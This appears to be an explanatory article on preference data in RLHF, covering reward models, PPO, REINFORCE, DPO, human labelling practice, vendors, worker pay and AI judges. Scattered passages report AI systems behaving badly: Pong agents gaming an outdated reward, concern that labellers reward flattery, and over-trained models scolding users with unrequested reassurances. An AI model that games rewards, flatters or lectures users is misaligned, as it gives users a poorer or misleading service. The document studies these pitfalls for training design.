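# Preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback: producing labelled training sets and testing them with suitable algorithms

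## What preference data are and how models learn from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers mostly apply it to language models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It then usually learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. RLHF comes after these stages and uses a preference dataset, which is a long list of comparisons between pairs of outputs.

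In one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, a person asks whether the machine knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The person marks GPT-4's answer as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses this comparison as its running example.

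The question is the prompt, the two answers are responses, and the person comparing them is the labeller, though a language model can also do this job as an AI judge. The better response is called chosen and the worse one rejected. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. The label records only which answer the labeller preferred, not how much better it is or whether the labeller cared about the correct name or the polite caveat. It also doesn't show that the chosen answer is right. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that both responses in a pair can be wrong and a model can still learn from the less wrong one.

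The policy is the model in training that will eventually answer users. The reward model is a second model that learns from the pairs to give any response a numerical score.

### Why compare at all

Preference data are useful when good behaviour is hard to define with a formula or demonstrate, because people can still compare two attempts and say which was better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a simple approximation may satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg well. Demonstrations also fail when a robot has many joints and a body very different from a person's. For text, Lambert takes it as a core intuition of the field that both people and AI judges find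 it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Tone and harmlessness are also hard to teach by example because there is no single correct answer to imitate.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. To rule out the effect of human inconsistency, they also trained one reward model on comparisons computed from the task's true reward and another on the true reward totals themselves. On simulated robotics tasks, the comparisons worked much better, probably because reward totals vary so widely in scale that they are hard to predict. On Atari games, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards, neither kind of label consistently worked better.

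The modern method starts with that 2017 work, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Labellers compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, covering less than 1% of what the agent did, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and labellers preferred the resulting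 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

### From pairs to a score

A label covers one pair, while training needs a score for every response the policy might produce, including those that no labeller has seen. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

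$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess ratings rest on the same idea, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting how often one beats the other.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. Training compares that prediction with the label through a loss, a number that is small when the prediction was good:

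$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

For this pair the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller had clicked the wrong button and marked the Zuma answer as chosen, the same scores would give that label a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset by raising the scores of chosen responses and lowering those of rejected ones. The size of each adjustment is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, so it is 0.27 for the correct label here and 0.73 for the flipped one. The mistaken label therefore produces an adjustment 2.7 times as large as the correct one, in the wrong direction, and the ratio grows as the reward model becomes more confident.

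The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a labeller's error rate falls towards zero as the score gap between two options widens, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. With a score gap of 5, this reduces the loss on a flipped label from 5.0 to 2.9.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. A reward of 2.0 is therefore not good in any absolute sense, and developers usually set the zero point by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the demonstrations their labellers had written averaged zero.

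The reward model is normally a language model whose last layer, which would predict the next token, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

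### From a score to a better policy

With a reward model in hand, the policy's training looks simple: produce responses that score highly. The trouble is that the reward model has only seen certain kinds of text and can be badly wrong about others. A policy that chases the score alone tends to end up in exactly those regions. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning:

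$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. The averaged log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the Ramaphosa answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$, which lowers the answer's score from 2.0 to 1.77. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training and stops the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer.

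The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the policy favour high-reward responses more strongly. Suppose the starting model gives our two answers equal probability, and the Ramaphosa answer's reward is one point higher. The best policy makes that answer 2.7 times as probable as the other when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta$ is 0.1.

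Nobody can compute that ideal policy directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each partial answer. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It goes over the same batch several times, which saves effort but risks changing the policy too much, so it limits, or "clips", the incentive to change each token's probability. At the usual setting, if a token with a probability of 0.10 led to more reward than expected, there is no further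 incentive to raise its probability once it passes 0.12. The policy then generates a new batch of answers. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

REINFORCE, from 1992, is older and simpler. It treats the whole response as one action, subtracts a baseline from the reward left after the drift penalty, and raises or lowers the response's probability in proportion to the result. A good baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. This "leave-one-out" version needs no critic. For example, if four responses earn rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first beats the average of the others by 1.33, so its probability rises. The second equals the average of the others, so its probability stays the same. The last two fall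 short by 0.67 each, so they become less likely.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF mostly does not need PPO's protections against large, unstable updates. Those protections were designed for policies that start from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained language model that already performs reasonably well. In their runs, clipping, which limits the size of updates, took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it changed little. PPO can also require four models in memory at once (policy, starting model, critic and reward model). REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and the base model.

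### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), due to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The trick is to run the formula for the ideal policy backwards. If the ideal policy is the starting policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, then the reward of a response must equal $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the ideal policy makes it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry only looks at differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

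$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's own change in log-probability in place of the score. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose that after some steps the Ramaphosa answer is 7.4 times as likely as it was (a log-ratio of +2) and the Zuma answer is 7.4 times less likely (−2). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket is 0.4, the implied probability is 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If the label were flipped, the loss would be 0.91.

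The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, though. If the Ramaphosa answer had become 2.7 times less likely and the Zuma answer 148 times less likely (log-ratios of −1 and −5), the loss would still be 0.51. DPO can therefore lower the loss on a pair while making the chosen response less likely, with the lost probability going to responses that appear nowhere in the dataset.

On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Ahmadian and colleagues found that leave-one-out REINFORCE beat both. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce or the Bradley-Terry assumption fits badly, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy is expressive enough to capture the preferences directly. The same preference pairs can therefore look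 better or worse in tests depending on the training algorithm.

### Whose responses, and labelled when

Preference data are on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained. The South African pair would not be on-policy for a new model, which wrote neither answer. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means that the responses come from the latest version of the model at every update. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for responses from a recent checkpoint or the same family of models. The argument for on-policy data is that models differ in their phrasing and mistakes, so comparing two answers from other models may teach the model being trained little about the responses it would produce. Lambert considers on-policy data important but concedes that the need for them is not well documented.

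Training methods also differ in when the labels are collected. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training gathers new labels as the policy changes. PPO and REINFORCE have features of both, because they always generate fresh responses but score them with a reward model whose own training labels may be months old. DPO in its basic form is offline and learns only from the responses in the dataset. When the model that wrote those responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

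Training can go wrong when the labels come from an outdated version of the agent. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the beginning of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not shown, and the reward model had captured only part of what mattered. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. Language-model developers mostly compromise by labelling in large batches and retraining between them. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle that can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy each time, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from the PPO models.

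### Preference data in 2026

Preference labels are no longer the preferred signal for much of training. If a program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run code against its tests, the result can serve as the reward without a labeller or a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. JetBrains used only this method for the reinforcement learning of its Mellum 2 models, because every prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the advantage as avoiding reward-model noise that could swamp the training signal.

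Preference data are still used for the remaining tasks, which *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines as those with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) credits preference tuning with making chat assistants helpful and polite, and says verifiable rewards are used for reasoning and agents. The South African question fits both categories. A program could check for the name Ramaphosa, but whether users want the caveat about changing political positions is a matter of taste.

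NVIDIA's recipe for one of its open models, in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), separates verifiable rewards from RLHF. The main stage uses verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, and the next covers software engineering. RLHF follows both, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. Other recipes combine the two methods. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) includes training runs in which a rule checks the mathematics and a reward model scores the chat, with the reward model's scores divided by 20 so that they do not outweigh the rule's. The division is also shifting, as the verifiable-reward stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers chat and safety as well as code. Rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one, extend automatic rewards to open-ended tasks, but the results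 depend heavily on the model that does the marking.

Many reward models are now generative, meaning that they write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these models generalised better than plain Bradley-Terry models. Generative reward models still learn from human comparisons. The training data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) include HelpSteer3, a human-labelled set from NVIDIA, and part of a collection of votes by visitors to the Arena website, who compare chatbots side by side.

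Fresh human labels are expensive, and developers differ on whether to buy them. NVIDIA added newly collected preference data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where RLHF is the main training for a dedicated "alignment teacher", a model strong at chat and attuned to human preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, instead took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. It left the human labels out of the RLHF training and used an off-the-shelf reward model to score the policy's own answers. Training on the unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding.

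## Collecting comparisons from people

A team collecting new human labels has to write instructions, find and test labellers, build the labelling interface, and choose a scale for the labels. After a pilot, it collects the labels in batches and retrains its model between batches. Outsiders know little about how the large companies do this. Lambert calls it one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to produce it.

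Three projects published enough detail to compare. Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions given to InstructGPT's labellers and described the test used to screen them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explained how Anthropic gathered the comparisons now known as HH-RLHF. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 comparisons and the complete labelling guidelines.

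### Writing the instructions

Labellers comparing outputs need to know which qualities to prioritise when they conflict. InstructGPT's instructions defined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave examples of each, such as that a helpful answer should not assume "the president" means the American one. For most tasks, labellers had to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. The exception was when one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labellers asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

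Those rules applied to the final evaluation. When labelling the training data, the contractors had put helpfulness first, because the researchers had not yet decided when a model should refuse a request. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones the evaluators applied.

Ouyang and colleagues kept rewriting the instructions as labellers found them confusing or inconsistent. They dropped a question asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering it took too much speculation about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class.

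Anthropic gave workers much less written guidance. Bai and colleagues mostly let them apply their own idea of what is helpful or harmful, and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

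At the other extreme, the HelpSteer3 guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and use length or complexity only to break ties. Labellers should judge mistakes by their severity rather than their number. For example, if the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England and gets both right. Labellers may search the web to check facts but may not use AI tools.

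Detailed instructions give the developer control, but they also have side effects on the trained model. HelpSteer3's code labellers had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels picked the better answer in 54.8% of the coding problems in JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the score was low because JudgeBench counts only the correctness of the code.

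### Finding and testing labellers

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labellers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared both with their own answers. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these responses out of seven. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this instead of hiring by demographic group, which the law did not allow. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing.

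If researchers choose labellers who agree with them, the dataset may reflect the researchers' taste. As a partial check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the screening had probably not picked people with very unusual preferences. But both groups came from the same narrow labour market. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

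Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose workers for their writing rather than for the quality of their labels. They invited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, on the theory that interesting writers would also be good judges. When the researchers later checked the labels, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, so the theory did not hold up well. They also hired through Upwork, where hourly pay made careful work easier to reward, but Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid by the task, were much faster.

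Crowd workers are quick and varied, but many can't tell whether a proof or a database query is right. For such tasks, NVIDIA's vendors required labellers to have a relevant degree or work experience. Wang and colleagues defend the cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest AI models. This shows that companies will pay for specialists, but it isn't a controlled comparison of specialists with cheaper labellers or AI judges.

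Product users are a third source. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users have real needs and are unpaid, but nobody has trained them. Lambert shows a pair from his own ChatGPT account in which the answers are so similar that any choice would be mostly noise. Depending on the application, a company may train on these votes or only use them to compare models.

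### One turn or a whole conversation

Anthropic's interface looked like an ordinary chat. The worker typed a message and picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. This format also covers follow-up questions, which are a large part of how people use chatbots.

The drawback is that each choice affects the rest of the conversation. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, so those conversations kept getting worse and the dataset had few examples of a model steering a bad conversation back to safety. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that workers continue from the better response instead.

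NVIDIA collected one label per conversation, on the last response. The prompts came from real conversations that users had shared, but NVIDIA replaced the original chatbot's replies with new ones written by other models. A user's second message can therefore refer to something that isn't in the new first reply. The team read about a hundred of these conversations before labelling began and judged the problem rare.

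The format also determines who can judge the answers. If workers choose at every turn, the person who writes the prompts has to be the judge, because the conversation can't wait for somebody else. The writer knows what the question meant, whereas Ouyang and colleagues, whose labellers mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, concede that a labeller could misread the customer's intention. However, prompt writers may reward answers that flatter them. Lambert raises this concern, inspired by John Schulman, a co-author of both PPO and InstructGPT, but leaves open whether somebody else should judge. Separate judges also let a team collect prompts without keeping a model running for every worker.

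He finds that designing these screens generally depends more on judgment than on science. Even the speed of a reply can change how intelligent a model seems, and hardly anyone has studied such effects.

### Ratings, rankings and ties

People can rate each response, say from 1 to 5, or rank several responses in order. Ratings show when every response is bad, which a ranking can't, and a team can still make pairs from them by matching the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. But people are less consistent when rating responses than when comparing them, as Christiano and colleagues found, so most teams train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information.

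InstructGPT's labellers first viewed each output on its own page, where they rated it from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions. They then ranked all the outputs on a second screen. A labeller who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs by reading nine texts, while collecting those pairs separately would mean reading 72. However, the pairs overlap, so they contain less information than 36 pairs from different prompts.

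Ties are harder to handle. InstructGPT's researchers encouraged labellers to mark a tie when two outputs were about equally good, then left tied pairs out of training. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint and discarded every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest level of preference. HelpSteer3's six-point scale also has no midpoint, and runs from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Forbidding ties makes labellers look harder for a difference, but they have to choose at random if they find none, and the developer still has to decide what to do with weak preferences.

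Labellers who aren't allowed to report ties also need a rule for breaking them, and that rule affects the labels. In HelpSteer3, labellers who consider two responses equal must mark the shorter one as slightly better. If three labellers all see a tie, the dataset will therefore record a slight but unanimous preference for the shorter response.

Anthropic and NVIDIA asked annotators how strong each preference was. Anthropic then treated all the remaining comparisons alike. When training its reward models, NVIDIA weighted each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better".

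### How HelpSteer3-Preference keeps or discards a label

The dataset has four parts, and the requirements for labellers differ between them. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

| Part | Comparisons | Vendor | Extra requirement | Where most labellers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | US 57%, UK 17% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17% |
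| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Software engineering experience | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7% |

The code part covers 14 programming languages (38% Python), and the multilingual part covers 13 natural languages (30% Chinese). No prompt combines specialities, so there are no coding requests in Korean, for example. Two different models answered each prompt, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024. The pairs are therefore off-policy for any model in training today.

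Labellers had to skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice and questions about events after July 2024. A reward model trained on these data has to generalise from other topics to score answers to such prompts.

For each comparison, the labeller wrote one or two sentences explaining the choice. The buyer can audit these reasons. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words about correctness in 49% and words about length or detail in 31%. In science and mathematics, 62% of the reasons mentioned correctness. The true shares are probably higher, because the search misses reasons phrased in other ways.

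Three to five people independently labelled each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also mark both responses as invalid, and one such vote removed the comparison. NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, if four labellers gave 2, 2, 1 and −2, NVIDIA dropped the −2, averaged the others to get 1.67 and recorded a 2. If the three closest scores differed by more than two points, as −2, 1 and 3 do, NVIDIA discarded the comparison. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 pass this test but their average rounds to zero, so NVIDIA released such comparisons as ties and did not use them to train reward models.

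These rules remove careless labels, but they also remove comparisons on which careful people disagree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large disagreement may mean the task was too subjective. Losing these comparisons is a drawback because much of the preference data developers still need concerns matters of taste. The filter also makes the labellers look more consistent than they were, since the dataset's published agreement figures cover only the comparisons that were kept.

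The scores may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset. They cluster around 2 and −2 in the three parts that Scale AI handled, but around zero in the part that Translated handled. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences, or the multilingual prompts in Translated's part may have been easier, with less difference between the responses. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right, and this matters when the training loss uses the strength of each preference.

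### Pilot, batches and a contract of half a million dollars

Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, which costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a batch delivered every week. The first weeks are a pilot, in which labellers get used to the task and the buyer finds out where the instructions are unclear. Buyers usually throw out more of these early batches than of later ones. If all six batches cost the same and the first two are unusable, the buyer has spent about $167,000 on calibration.

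By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. For this to happen, the buyer needs working training code and evaluations before the first delivery, because otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to change. A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks with no improvement, still paying for comparisons between responses from a model it doesn't trust.

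Buyers often cannot postpone collection, because vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding, and a buyer who delays may lose the slot. Unused data also go stale, because they become less on-policy as the model changes. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model, and he considers this a normal cost of the work.

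Vendors have much of the bargaining power. According to Lambert, they give priority to famous or large customers and discount the first batches to attract buyers. Some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which helps to explain why open datasets are rare. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a filtering step between generating the responses and sending them to people, to reduce human labour.

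Anthropic ran its own version of the weekly cycle in 2022. Workers first compared responses from a model not yet trained with RLHF, producing 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. Anthropic trained a reward model on these and used it for best-of-N sampling, drawing N responses (most often 16) and keeping the one with the highest score. That stage produced another 52,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness. Workers made the final 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, while talking to RLHF-trained models that Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks.

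The weekly updates added very good responses, which the earlier data had lacked, and workers clearly preferred the resulting models. Bai and colleagues warn that the workers probably also improved over the same period, which could explain part of the gain. They therefore ran controlled experiments that held the amount of data constant, and the results supported updating.

### Who does the work in 2026

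*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Cox worked from leaked documents and had seen some of the prompts. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user wanted, then criticise several possible replies and rate each from 1 to 7. They also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Both summaries help with the long-standing problem that the judge did not write the prompt, but the memory summary shows a stranger more of the user's life.

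OpenAI hides usernames and filters the conversations for personal details, though it admits the filter can miss some. The setting that permits this use is on by default for consumer accounts. Anthropic also has people review conversations, but only from users who have opted in, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's report.

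The instructions for Project Lily are mostly about ChatGPT's manner. It should flatter less, use fewer emojis and not pretend to have had experiences, so it can say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." Reviewers flag obvious errors but do not otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Reviewers earn over $50 an hour.

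Mercor organises this work and says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. 凤凰网's article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a Mercor worker under the name Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. After an interview with an AI called Melvin, she had to install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, for a client the managers would not name. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer was to rate chatbot conversations. It arrived on a Sunday evening, and the training call was 45 minutes after she signed.

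Katya's first project reflects a change in what AI companies buy. 凤凰网 reports that models trained on simple ratings learned to sound intelligent but were not reliable enough, so companies now pay professionals to write criteria for good work in their field. These criteria are the basis for the rubrics that many developers use as automatic rewards.

High hourly rates do not guarantee careful labels. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. The platform withheld pay for any task that ran over the limit, and the number of workers on the project tripled, so they had to compete for tasks. A labeller who stops to check a fact under these conditions may go unpaid for the task. Translated told NVIDIA that it limits new sign-ups to prevent that kind of competition.

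Many data workers earn far less than Mercor's professionals. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The survey is small, comes from organisations that campaign for these workers, and covers other data work besides preference labelling.

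## Using AI models to do the labelling

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports that having a person compare two responses costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10, while a model such as GPT-4o will label a pair for less than a cent. He advises newcomers to start with AI labels and expects most projects to add human ones as they grow.

### How a judge labels one pair

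Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in detail in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The prompt to the AI judge starts with instructions, which can be a bare question or the kind of guidance that human labellers get. A few worked examples may follow. The text and the two responses come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so that the judge's next token should be "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues rescale the probabilities of these two tokens to sum to 1, rather than just taking the likelier token.

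They then ask again with the responses in the opposite order and average the two results, because judges can favour a response for its position. Suppose a judge compares the two answers about the South African president. If it gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.8 when that answer comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.7.

A reward model learns less abruptly from such a "soft" label than from a person's click. The half-trained reward model in the earlier example predicted a 73% chance that the Ramaphosa answer would win. A click on that answer raises the prediction, with an adjustment of 0.27. A soft label of 0.7 is 0.03 below the prediction, so training lowers the prediction slightly.

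Token probabilities are often unavailable. Most providers of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) don't reveal them. Without them, the judge has to write out its verdict, and the developer needs a rule for pairs where the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) records these pairs as ties.

Lee and colleagues found that a model's labels were consistently closer to human ones when they prompted it for an explanation before the verdict. A developer can also sample several explanations and average the verdicts, or take a majority vote among different models.

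Instead of choosing between two responses, a judge can score each one. Lee and colleagues tried a scale from 1 to 10, weighting each score by its probability, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. Scores seem harder to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added features that judges like but that don't improve a response. About 35% of pairwise choices flipped, compared with 9% of absolute scores. Choices can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when it had to choose, and on many questions with almost no score gap, its pick changed from run to run.

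### Constitutional AI and the comparison with human labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started this line of work. Anthropic used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model produce all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the judging prompt included one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. Under one principle, the model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principles serve the same purpose as a guide for human labellers, but the developer can reword one and have the model relabel the whole dataset.

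Varying the principle gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout, and soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned step by step, however, it usually chose a response in its explanation, and its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

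Crowd workers found the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained with human harmlessness labels. With too much training, though, the models scolded users or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers on sensitive subjects. Anthropic softened some of the principles in response.

Lee and colleagues at Google directly compared human and AI labels, which earlier work had not done. They trained one set of policies on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 language model, then had people judge the results. They called training on AI labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term from the Anthropic paper.

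| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
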